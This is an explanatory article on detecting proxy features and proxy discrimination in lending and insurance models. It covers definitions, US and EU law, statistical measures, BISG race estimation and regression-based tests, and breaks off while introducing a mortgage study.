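# Detecting proxy features and proxy discrimination in decision models

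## What makes an input a proxy

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, what to charge, whom to interview and who receives a service. Such a model takes facts about a person, called inputs, and returns a score or a decision. Many countries restrict decisions based on race, sex, disability and certain other characteristics, which lawyers call protected attributes. The usual precaution is to leave these attributes out of the inputs, but this often fails because a remaining input, or several in combination, can carry much the same information. Such an input is called a proxy. When a model uses a proxy in a way that a court or a critic judges wrongful, this is usually called proxy discrimination, although authors disagree about which cases the term should cover.

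### Postcode and race

The postcode is the standard example of a proxy, and its use as one predates machine learning. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues describe redlining as the practice of denying services to residents of neighbourhoods that a firm treats as risky because of their racial or ethnic composition. Where people of different races live in different parts of a city, a lender can do this using applicants' addresses, without ever asking their race. As recently as 2023, the US Justice Department accused City National Bank, of Los Angeles, of refusing to underwrite mortgages in mostly Black and Latino communities. The bank had to pay more than $31 million, which WTOP News' *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* (2026) describes as the largest redlining settlement in the department's history.

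A trained model can reproduce the effect of redlining without anyone deliberately choosing postcode as a proxy for race. Machine learning builds a model by searching past cases for patterns that predict an outcome, called the target variable, such as whether a borrower will default. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, imagines a bank that trains such a model on twenty years of loan records. The records contain nothing about skin colour, but people in one postcode often defaulted, so the model marks down applicants from there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the refusals fall on one racial group.

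Zuiderveen Borgesius explains this by citing *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), which describes "redundant encodings", where other columns in the data also happen to encode membership in the protected class. Deleting the race column therefore leaves information about race in the other columns. Even data about other people can reveal membership in a protected class. In a 2009 study that Zuiderveen Borgesius also cites, Jernigan and Mistree predicted the sexual orientation of Facebook users from the share of their friends who identified as gay men.

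Barocas and Selbst point out that criteria relevant to a decision are often also reliable proxies for a protected attribute, so withholding them makes the model less accurate. Weerts and colleagues note that if the target variable itself differs between groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that difference, whichever inputs it uses.

How much information about race remains in a data set after race is removed has to be measured, and the phrase "redundant encodings" can overstate it. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* examined health records in which race may be missing. A machine-learning model using names and geography estimated race better than BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding), an established method that uses surname and address. Adding other electronic health information improved the estimates little, and they remained noisy.

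### Capacity and use

An invented lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Each lives in one of two postcodes, with 80% of group A in North and 80% of group B in South. Half of each group has a high income, independently of postcode. The model approves anyone who lives in North or has a high income. It does not use group membership as an input.

| | North, high income | North, low income | South, high income | South, low income | Approved |
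|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 300 of 500 (60%) |

The model refuses only the applicants in the "South, low income" column, and four-fifths of them are in group B. This creates a 30-percentage-point group gap, which is the difference in average outcome between the groups.

Calling a postcode a proxy could mean two things, which *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) illustrates with a pair of sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is about where people live. It concerns proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recover the protected attribute from the input. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is about a model, and it concerns proxy use, which is how far the input changes the output.

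The lender's postcode has both capacity and use. Guessing A for every resident of North and B for every resident of South would be correct for 800 of the 1,000 applicants, and the model's decision for each of the 500 low-income applicants depends entirely on postcode. The model uses income just as heavily, since income determines the outcome for all 500 applicants in South. But low income is equally common in A and B, so income has no capacity to predict a person's group, and there is no reason to call it a proxy for the group.

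An input can also have the capacity to predict a person's group without the decision rule using that capacity. Suppose the lender changes its rule and approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. The postcode still predicts the group correctly four times in five, and it may still be in the applicant's file, but moving an applicant from North to South no longer changes the decision. Both groups now have an approval rate of 50%. Weerts and colleagues make the same point with photographs of faces. A modern learning algorithm could probably predict skin colour from them, but a system built on those photographs does not necessarily use this capacity against anyone.

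Capacity is also less fixed than the lender's figures suggest. It can belong to a combination of inputs. In an example of Tschantz's, the language someone speaks at home becomes a much stronger sign of being an immigrant once one also knows which country the home is in. Capacity also varies with the population. A correlation might be strong across the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta, and it is not obvious which of these should count for a model sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta. With so many ways to measure capacity, an auditor who keeps trying them can find some in almost any input. Use is nearly as common, because some training methods give a little weight to every input that helps at all. Tschantz advises looking at the size of both capacity and use, and starting with the largest.

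### Dependence, effect or intention

If an auditor finds both capacity and use, whether this amounts to proxy discrimination depends on the definition. Tschantz's survey groups definitions by whether they rest on statistical dependence, causal effect or intention.

Under the simplest definitions, any input that correlates with a protected attribute, such as race, is a proxy for it. Tschantz considers a genetic test for the sickle-cell trait, whose result correlates with race because the trait is more common in some racial groups than in others. But if the model's task is to predict sickle-cell anaemia, the result is relevant because of the disease, and calling it a proxy for race seems odd however strong the correlation is. Datta and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the input and the attribute to predict each other. This rules out some cases but still admits strange ones.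 Where changing rooms are segregated by sex, the room a gym member uses is a perfect proxy for sex, even in a model that only predicts which exit the member will want to use. Kraemer and colleagues avoid the sickle-cell problem by counting an input as a proxy only if the protected attribute is more strongly associated with the outcome than the input is.

Some lawyers nevertheless want a purely statistical test, because a court could apply it. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes measuring the mutual information between a model's decisions and the protected attribute, which is how much one can learn about a person's group from the decision. For two groups of equal size, the scale runs from 0 bits (nothing) to 1 bit (everything). The law would presume proxy discrimination above some ceiling (Swisher uses 0.1 bits as an illustration), without anyone having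 to identify the input responsible. Fagan (2025) similarly suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on "proxy power" over time. Whether the invented lender passes depends on the measure. Its decisions carry about 0.09 bits of information about the group, so it would pass under Swisher's illustrative ceiling, but it would fail the older four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. That rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the best-treated group's rate as evidence of disparate impact, and group B's rate is 67% of group A's.

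A causal definition also requires that the use of the proxy bring about the gap between groups, since a model can use a proxy and have a gap that comes from another part of its calculation. Tschantz sketches an experiment to distinguish these cases. An auditor takes many data sets, removes the suspect input from a random half of them, runs the model on them all, and checks whether decisions and group membership are less often correlated in the altered half. The result may depend on seemingly minor choices, such as whether the auditor deletes the value, marks it as missing or replaces it with the average. Running the existing model on the altered data tests that model, whereas retraining on the altered data tests the learning method. Other causal definitions concern why the input is linked to the protected attribute or to the outcome. Kilbertus and colleagues count only inputs that are causally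 downstream of the protected attribute, and Prince and Schwarcz require that the input be useful to the firm at least partly because its use harms the protected group.

Intention is the oldest criterion, and redlining meets it. But a lender may want a gap and fail to produce one, or produce one by accident. Most authors in Tschantz's survey think intent makes matters worse but do not require it. Alexander and Cole, however, hesitate to condemn an institution that unknowingly selects by a proxy, though they concede that rewarding ignorance is uncomfortable. Grimmelmann and Westreich give what seems to be the decisive reply for anyone interested in detection, which is that employers would have a reason not to examine their models if liability depended on what they knew about them.

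Tschantz ends without choosing a definition, and argues that the label fits better the more of these relations hold and the more strongly they hold, with no sharp line. Research that tries to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such will either adopt an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification. Readers therefore learn rather little from a report that a model "contains a proxy" until they know which relation the auditor measured.

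### Who decides that an input is racial

Gamal argues in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* that the law has not drawn a line between proxies and other inputs that correlate with race, and that no statistical technique can. Developers often remove postcodes but keep other inputs that correlate with race just as closely, and they seldom explain the difference. Judges have done much the same. In *Rice v. Cayetano*, the US Supreme Court held that ancestry was a proxy for race in a Hawaiian voting rule, although the rule admitted some white voters and excluded some Polynesians. In *Williams v. Dart*, a case about bail in Chicago, an appeals court accepted neighbourhood and arrest history as plausible proxies but declined to say the same of the pending criminal charge, where racial disparities are also well documented. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*, another appeals court refused to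 treat an employer's objection to locked hair as racial because people can change their hairstyle, although they can also change their postcode.

More fundamentally, Gamal argues that race and its proxies are not separate to begin with. Officials have used the supposed proxies to decide what race a person was. In the late nineteenth century, US census takers had instructions to classify people of mixed white and Native American descent by the community they lived in. If residence helped determine a person's race, then race is not a fixed quantity that a method can subtract from residence.

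This is a strong objection to any claim to have produced a race-neutral input. It is a weaker objection to an auditor who only compares approval rates across self-reported groups, since that comparison does not require race to be a natural kind. Gamal would answer that someone must still decide how large a gap to tolerate, and that this decision is political. Swisher largely agrees, saying that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that the four-fifths rule is no less so.

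### Two legal theories

US law has two theories of discrimination, and evidence that matters under one may be irrelevant under the other. Disparate treatment means deciding on the protected attribute itself, or on a stand-in chosen for that purpose. Under the constitutional precedents that Swisher reviews, a neutral rule counts as intentional discrimination only if the decision-maker adopted it at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A detector therefore has to look for both proxy use and the reason for it. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that has unequal effects without adequate justification. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) sets out the usual three steps for housing: the plaintiff proves that a practice has a discriminatory effect, the defendant proves that the practice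 is necessary to a legitimate interest, and the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. Motive is irrelevant under this theory, so the detector has to find the unequal effect, the practice that causes it and the alternatives. The nearest terms in EU law are direct and indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination there requires no intent. On the reading of Weerts and colleagues, a model discriminates directly if it applies, to someone's disadvantage, a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. The EU's Court of Justice has found such a link between pregnancy and sex, but a postcode that both groups share would probably not qualify.

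The US federal government is retreating from disparate impact. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, issued a rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal statute against credit discrimination. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test" from the regulation and states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Fair-housing groups sued in Washington in May but did not seek a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on 21 July, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027. In mid-November the bureau was urging the judge to uphold the rule, Perera reported in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (2026). By then two other organisations had filed a second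 suit in Massachusetts, which Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its own disparate-impact regulation, but a 2015 Supreme Court decision still allows such claims under the Fair Housing Act itself.

Some states are moving the other way. Illinois Public Act 104-0744, signed on 31 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers lenders, credit-card issuers, employers and some public accommodations. According to the National Law Review, it prohibits "criteria or methods" with a discriminatory effect unless they are necessary to a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest that no less discriminatory practice could serve. The act does not mention artificial intelligence, but its wording is broad enough to cover credit-scoring models. In employment cases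 the complainant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, while in credit cases the lender must prove that none does. If the invented lender did business in Illinois, it would have to show that no other rule could serve its purpose with a gap smaller than 30 points.

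## Measuring how much an input reveals about group membership

An auditor can measure proxy capacity without seeing the model. This requires records of people's inputs and of their protected attribute, and a measure of how closely the two are associated. Several measures are in common use, and they can give very different impressions of the same input.

### Correlation and mutual information

Correlation is the most familiar measure. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For the invented lender, coding North and group A as 1 and South and group B as 0 gives a correlation of 0.6. This works because there are only two postcodes. Two hundred postcodes would have no natural order, so the correlation would depend on how they were numbered. Correlation also misses relationships that are far from straight. If most members of a group have middle incomes,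 income may reveal a lot about membership even though the correlation is close to zero.

Mutual information, which Swisher proposed for a model's decisions, also works for a single input. It depends only on how often each value occurs in each group, so the values need no order and the relationship can have any shape. In the lender's data, learning where someone lives removes about 0.28 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about their group. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, use a normalised version, which is high only if the input and the attribute predict each other:

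1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

X is the input and Z the protected attribute. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the attribute is known, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. For the lender's postcode, H(X|Z) and H(Z|X) are 0.72 bits each and H(X,Z) is 1.72 bits, so the score is only about 0.16. The same postcode scores 0.6, 0.28 or 0.16 depending on the measure, although guessing the group from it is right four times in five. A cut-off chosen for one measure therefore can't be used for another.

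Correlation and mutual information are also averages over the whole population, so they can hide a strong link that holds for only some people. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with Adult, a widely used dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The input with the most mutual information about sex was a person's relationship to the householder, which scored 0.271, far below a perfect proxy. But a table of counts shows that only one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands was a woman, and only three of the 2,331 wives were men. Everyone else has values such as "own child" or "not in family", which reveal much less about sex and pull the average down.

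Mutual information is an average, so it can also mislead on legal questions. In a country without same-sex marriage, people who have only same-sex relationships will never have married, while straight people may be married, divorced, widowed or single. Mutual information between marital status and sexual orientation would be modest, yet Weerts and colleagues think a credit model that favors married applicants there would discriminate directly. They recommend inspecting the table of counts, but some counts may be small. In the Adult dataset, for example, all 23 people born in Laos were Asian or Pacific Islander. An auditor who checks every value of every input against every group and subgroup will find some striking patterns by chance.

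Measuring inputs one at a time also misses combinations. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Once the school has plenty of female graduates, neither attendance nor age reveals much about a person's sex, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is a man. Combinations can include many more inputs than this. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) reports a proxy for race made up of 58 inputs that was stronger than any single one.

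### Predicting the attribute from the inputs

An auditor can detect combinations of inputs that reveal group membership by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs at once. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues turned this into a test that an outsider can run without access to a firm's model in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). They reason that if nobody can predict the attribute from the inputs, no decision based on those inputs can treat the groups very differently.

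The balanced error rate measures how well a classifier predicts group membership by averaging its error rates in the two groups. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one group is small. If one group makes up 3% of the population, a classifier that always guesses the other group is right 97% of the time, but its balanced error rate is 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

To apply the four-fifths rule, an auditor can treat a firm's decisions as guesses about group membership. Each acceptance counts as a guess that the person belongs to the favoured group, and each refusal as a guess that they belong to the disadvantaged group. If the decisions break the four-fifths rule, the balanced error rate of these guesses is at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the firm accepts. So if even the best possible classifier has a higher balanced error rate than this, no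 decision rule that accepts a share β of the disadvantaged group can break the four-fifths rule, and the auditor can certify the data.

The invented lender accepts 60% of group B, which puts the limit at 42.5%. Guessing the group from the lender's decisions has a balanced error rate of 35%, and guessing it from the postcode has a rate of 20%. Both are below the limit, so the data fail. They would also fail if the lender approved people on income alone. The limit would then be 43.75% and the error rate from the postcode would still be 20%, so the auditor would refuse to certify a rule with no gap between the groups. Failing the test means only that someone could build a discriminatory rule from these inputs.

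Passing is more informative if the classifier is good, but a poor one may miss a pattern that the firm's own model can use. Weerts and colleagues therefore suggest using the same kind of model that the firm deploys. In experiments on three data sets, including Adult, Feldman and colleagues found that the only wrongly certified cases were very close to the limit. However, they first deleted every categorical feature without a natural order, because their method for altering the data requires an order. This would have removed relationship to the householder, the strongest proxy for sex in Adult, before the test began.

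The certificate also provides little assurance when a firm accepts very few applicants. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) points out that a high balanced error rate does not by itself rule out disparate impact. If a firm accepts 2 in 1,000 applicants from one group and 1 in 1,000 from another, the second group's acceptance rate is half the first's, but guessing the group from the decisions has a balanced error rate of 49.95%. Feldman and colleagues saw that firms could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from a protected group and hiring few of them.

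A modern lender is more likely to have the opposite problem. Datta and colleagues expect almost any protected attribute to be predictable from enough inputs. If so, nearly every large data set will fail, and the failure will not show which inputs to examine.

### The distributional proxy test

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, returns to measuring single inputs and looks for cases where an input reveals more about group membership than its average suggests. Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in them.

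The test takes one input and one group at a time:

1. Split the input into regions. For a category, each value is a region. For a number, the regions might be ten bands with equal numbers of people.
2. Calculate the share of people in each region who belong to the group.
3. Take the largest of these shares.
4. Compare it with a threshold, T. If the share reaches T, the input is a proxy for that group.

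The result depends heavily on the size of the regions. A single region containing everyone would give the group's share of the population, while regions of one person each would always give a maximum of 100%. Smaller regions make smaller pockets detectable but produce more false alarms, and a pocket that straddles a boundary is diluted on both sides. Because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, Sharma recommends comparing T with the lower end of a confidence interval.

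It might seem natural to set T at 95% for every group, but this would demand far more evidence for small groups than for large ones. Sharma measures evidence by the Bayes factor, B, which is the number of times by which being in a region multiplies the odds of belonging to the group. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the group makes up half the population, the odds start at 1 to 1, so B must be 19. If it makes up 3%, the odds start at 3 to 97, and B must be 19 × 97/3, or about 614. Sharma instead fixes B and works out the threshold for each group from its base rate, π, which is its share of the population:

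T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

| Base rate (π) | B needed to reach a share of 95% | T if B is fixed at 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

In the invented lender's data, South is 80% group B and the population is 50% group B. Living in South therefore raises the odds of being in group B from 1:1 to 4:1, so the Bayes factor is 4. The postcode is a proxy if the lender requires a Bayes factor of 3, which puts T at 75%, but not if it requires 19. Sharma leaves this choice to the firm and suggests calibrating it on inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This makes existing practice the standard, so a lender that has long tolerated strong proxies will end up with a lenient test.

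Sharma first tried the test on synthetic data with 10,000 records and a group making up 20% of the population. At B = 19 the threshold was 82.6%. The share of group members rose gradually in one input and jumped in a narrow band in the middle of another. A third input had a value that revealed membership but occurred in only 1% of records. The table gives the average results when the true strength of association was exactly 19.

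| Input | Largest share found | Mutual information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 81% | 0.204 | 0.57 |
| Narrow band | 78% | 0.098 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 74% | 0.009 | 0.16 |

Correlation almost entirely missed the narrow band, and mutual information almost entirely missed the rare value. The largest share stayed on a similar scale for all three inputs, but it fell below the threshold each time, so the test would often miss a proxy that only just qualifies. At a strength of 40, all three averages were above the threshold. Sharma designed these inputs to show the weakness of averages, and they provide little evidence of how common such pockets are in lending data.

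On the Adult dataset, with B again at 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, "wife" as a proxy for being female, and nine countries of birth as proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information would have ranked the United States above all nine, because being born there is common and makes membership of that group less likely. But fixing the Bayes factor can produce odd results for very small groups. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other" race, although only about 20% of the people born there were in that category. That was enough to meet the threshold because the category made up just 0.8% of the dataset. A court looking for an "inextricable link" would be unlikely to accept 20% as one.

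The choice of B also affects which inputs are flagged in a second public data set, on incomes in California in 2018. Sharma reports that having no high-school diploma was a proxy for belonging to "some other race", with a Bayes factor of 3.2. Sharma had lowered B to 3 for that experiment; at 19, the input would not have been flagged. Sharma then adjusts flagged inputs instead of deleting them, a remedy discussed later. The test cannot detect combinations, since several inputs can each stay below T and still reveal the group jointly. To check for both pockets and combinations, an auditor would have to run the test alongside a classifier like Feldman and colleagues'.

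### Estimating race when nobody has recorded it

All these tests require data on each person's group membership, which lenders often lack. US mortgage records include race, but the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains that car lenders and other non-mortgage lenders are generally not allowed to collect it. These lenders usually estimate it with BISG.

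BISG combines two facts from the census: how common a surname is within each racial group, and what share of a neighbourhood's residents belong to each group. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the rule, in which the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to":

Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(surname | race) × Pr(race | place)

Suppose an applicant lives in South, which is 20% group A and 80% group B, and has a surname that is four times as common in A as in B. BISG gives a probability of 50% for each group, since 20 × 4 equals 80 × 1. A newer version of BISG also uses first names in the same way.

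The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are independent within each racial group. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) shows that they are not, and that this causes systematic errors. For instance, BISG has a single category for Asian and Pacific Islander people, but people of Vietnamese and of Indian descent tend to have different surnames and may well live in different places. The census also tabulates only surnames that occur at least 100 times, which leaves out many minority names. *Imputing race* compares several methods on US pandemic loans for which borrowers had reported their race, and warns that the choice of method can change a study's conclusions.

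Further errors come from how auditors use the probabilities. According to Auto Finance News, BISG's creator, Marc Elliott, says he designed it to compare large groups and that guessing one person's race is inherently harder. Many auditors still turn the probabilities into labels, for example by counting anyone above 50% or 80% as a member of the group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can inflate a group gap. In the invented lender's data, labelling everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B gives approval rates of 100% and 50%, a gap of 50 points when the true gap is 30. The error arises because the auditor counts the members of B who live in North as A, and the lender approves everyone in North.

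Using the probabilities as weights avoids this. If each resident of North counts as 80% A and 20% B, and each resident of South as the reverse, the approval rates come out at 90% and 60%. These are correct, but only because A and B have the same approval rate within each postcode. Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications that did record race, estimating it from location alone. Labelling overstated the gaps, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off to 90% made the labels more certain, but it left 63% of applicants unlabelled and increased the overstatement. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, 2023) also finds that BISG's errors generally shrink estimated gaps, and offers a correction that reduced the error by up to 84% in a test on North Carolina voters. BISG estimates supported a $98 million penalty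 against a car lender, and critics argued that they had exaggerated the disparity. Errors in estimated race also distort regression audits that include it, which the next section describes.

BISG also weakens Sharma's test. Suppose it gives every true member of a group a probability of 90% and everyone else 10%. A region where 95% of people are members will then appear to have only 86%, so at B = 19 the test will miss this proxy if the group makes up half the population. Sharma's solution is to lower the threshold by the expected effect of such errors, but this assumes that the errors are unrelated to the input being tested. That assumption fails for postcodes, because BISG calculates race partly from the address. An auditor who tests a postcode against BISG estimates will largely recover the neighbourhood's census figures, regardless of the applicants' actual race. A lender without recorded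 race therefore cannot use the test on postcodes, the best-known proxy.

### How lenders sort their inputs

In practice, lenders rely heavily on judgement. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in US consumer finance for *The Fair Lending Model*. Most firms first look for protected attributes among a model's inputs and ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then check whether any inputs correlate highly with a protected attribute.

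Institutions often record the results in red, yellow and green lists. Models may not use red inputs, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. A green input can still reveal a lot about race. Credit scores, for example, differ clearly between racial groups, but Sharma notes that reviewers have agreed to accept them. The lists combine how much an input reveals about group membership with whether reviewers think its use is justified, and someone who sees only the colour cannot tell which of the two decided it.

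There is also no agreed level at which a correlation becomes too high. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that regulators had given no "concrete, crispy, guidance" on testing. Practice converged where regulators had been specific. Interviewees described BISG as an industry standard, and one credited the CFPB's 2014 paper on the method for that. Lenders may also test only some legally protected attributes. An engineer said that fair-lending tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex, because firms believed regulators were content with that.

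Many lenders also keep demographic data from the people who build their models, for fear that race will influence the models. A separate team runs the tests, and at some firms the builders may not see the results. The people who choose the inputs may therefore never learn how much those inputs reveal about group membership. All the interviews took place before the CFPB's 2026 rule, and several participants said their firms would not do this work without regulatory pressure.

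None of these tests uses the model, so even a lender that did all of this well would not know whether its model discriminates by proxy. In the invented lender's data, postcode has a correlation of 0.6 with group membership and a Bayes factor of 4, whether the model uses postcode or only income. Training on similar records could produce either kind of model. Weerts and colleagues note that a model is unlikely to use a proxy that does not help it predict the target, and that a training method that penalises complexity may ignore the proxy if another input is more informative.

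## Comparing the model with one that is told the protected attribute

An auditor can check whether a model's predictions rely on a proxy by fitting the model twice, once without the protected attribute, such as race, and once with it. An input that was partly standing in for race should matter less once race is in the model. The test usually requires a record of each person's race and the outcome the firm wants to predict, such as the cost of their insurance claims.

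### How the coefficients move

Suppose the 1,000 people in the running example buy car insurance. As before, 80% of group A live in North and 80% of group B live in South. Each member of A costs the insurer 100 a year in claims and each member of B costs 200, wherever they live. An insurer that sees only postcodes will predict the average cost in each, which is 120 in North (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200) and 180 in South. In a regression of cost on postcode, living in South therefore has a coefficient of 60. Adding group membership to the regression reduces this coefficient to 0 and gives membership of B a coefficient of 100, because postcode predicted cost only by indicating the customer's group.

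Now suppose that everyone in North costs 120 and everyone in South costs 180, perhaps because South has more dangerous roads. The insurer charges the same prices as before, and B still pays 36 more than A on average. But this time adding group membership leaves the postcode's coefficient at 60. Neither a test of how well postcode predicts group nor a comparison of average prices would distinguish this case from the first.

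Econometricians know this effect as omitted-variable bias. In a linear regression, the shift has an exact formula:

shift in the input's coefficient = κ × δ

Here κ is the protected attribute's own coefficient in the second model, and δ is how much the attribute changes with the input when the other inputs stay fixed. The share of B rises from 20% in North to 80% in South, so δ is 0.6. In the first case κ is 100, so the shift is 60. In the second case κ is 0, so there is no shift, however well the postcode predicts group. The test has a weakness when the regression omits a real cause of claims that differs between groups, because race may pick up that cause's effect and make κ too large.

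### Credit scores and car insurance

The best-known use of this test is *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study that the US Congress ordered from the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency. Car insurers use these scores, which summarise a customer's credit history, to predict claims. According to insideARM, the data came from five insurers with 27% of the market. The commission obtained customers' race from Social Security records. About 26% of Black customers had scores in the lowest tenth and 3% in the highest.

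The commission first checked whether scores predicted claims within each racial group. They did, although the results for the smaller groups were noisy. If they had not, the scores would have been only a proxy for race, like postcode in the first example above. The commission then checked whether claims differed between groups after allowing for other risk factors, because if they did not, the scores could not predict claims by standing in for race. For collision cover, insurers had paid out 43% more for Black customers and 33% more for Hispanic customers than for white customers. For damage to other people's property, only Asian customers had significantly higher claims, and their scores were about average.

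Finally, the commission added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its models. Before this change, customers with scores in the lowest tenth cost 2.03 times as much in collision claims as those in the highest tenth. The change lowered this ratio to 1.93. The ratio also fell from 2.20 to 2.10 for bodily injury and from 1.95 to 1.74 for comprehensive cover, which includes theft. There was no such fall for property damage.

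The commission also calculated how much using scores changed each group's average predicted cost. It did the same for several other inputs, including a measure of local accident risk that it had built.

| Change in predicted cost | Scores, without controls | Scores, with controls | Local risk, without controls | Local risk, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black customers | +10% | +8.9% | +5.4% | +4.7% |
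| Hispanic customers | +4.2% | +3.5% | +3.3% | +2.2% |
| Asian customers | −4.9% | −4.8% | +4.4% | +3.6% |

On this measure, the proxy effect of the scores was 1.1 percentage points for Black customers and 0.7 for Hispanic customers, and the commission concluded that scores had little effect as a proxy. Adding the controls reduced the effect of local risk on Hispanic customers by a third, twice the proportional reduction for the scores.

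The commission added race, ethnicity and income together, so these figures do not isolate the effect of race alone. It also warned that the result for comprehensive cover might be misleading. Black and Hispanic people were more often victims of car theft, but the commission's measure of local risk reflected accidents. Race may therefore have acted as a proxy for the local theft rate, rather than another variable acting as a proxy for race. One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted the data.

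Consumer groups had a different complaint. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the commission of downplaying the racial impact of the scores (Consumer Federation of America, 2007). Wu was concerned with the whole 10% increase, which is what matters for disparate impact, whereas the commission based its conclusion on the 1.1 points that disappeared with the controls. The other 8.9 points are not necessarily justified, since the commission itself said there was too little evidence to judge why credit history predicts car-insurance claims.

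### Pricing without the inference

A firm can use the same comparison to remove a proxy effect from its predictions. Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) applies it to models that predict which unemployed workers will exhaust their benefits. If the modeller drops race, other inputs absorb its effect. Pope and Sydnor instead include race when estimating the coefficients, then give everyone the same average value for race when making predictions. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022), by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, describes a similar method for insurance models of any form.

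Let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of a customer with inputs x in group d. The price from a model that never sees the group, and the price that Lindholm and colleagues propose, are both averages of this cost over the groups:

blind price = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

averaged price = Σ μ(x, d) × w(d)

P(d | x) is the share of people with inputs x who belong to group d. It varies between postcodes, so the blind price depends on inferred group membership. The weights w(d) are the same for every customer, and a natural choice is each group's share of the population. When cost depends only on group, the averaged price is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 in both postcodes, so the difference of 60 disappears. When cost depends only on postcode, the prices stay at 120 and 180, and B still pays 36 more on average. These prices still count as "discrimination-free", which here means only that they do not depend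 on inferred group membership.

When cost depends only on group, averaging lowers the price for the 100 members of A who live in South from 180 to 150. They cost 100 each. It raises the price for the 100 members of B in North from 120 to 150. Prices also become less accurate, with the root-mean-square error rising from 40 to 50.

The choice of weights matters if the cost difference between the groups varies by place. Suppose members of B cost 300 in South instead of 200. Equal weights give prices of 150 and 200, but weights of 80% for A and 20% for B give 120 and 140. With equal weights, the insurer would also collect an average of 175 per customer while paying out 190, so it would have to raise all its prices. The Federal Trade Commission had to make a similar adjustment when it took the score coefficients from the model with controls and the other coefficients from the model without them.

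In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm and colleagues later used this idea to measure how much proxy discrimination an existing set of prices contains. Their score is the average squared distance between the actual prices and the closest set of prices that avoids inference about group, divided by the variance of the actual prices. For the insurer whose costs depend only on group, both quantities are 900, so the score is 1, which is the maximum. If costs depend only on postcode, the score is 0. They then divide the score among the inputs using sensitivity analysis, a family of methods for tracing variation in a result to its sources. When two inputs reveal the same thing about group membership, the division depends on the method.

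### Better models and inferred race

Many machine-learning models have no single coefficient for each input, but researchers can still compare their predictions with and without race. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did this for US mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022). They predicted default using a traditional logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and examined why switching methods affected racial groups differently.

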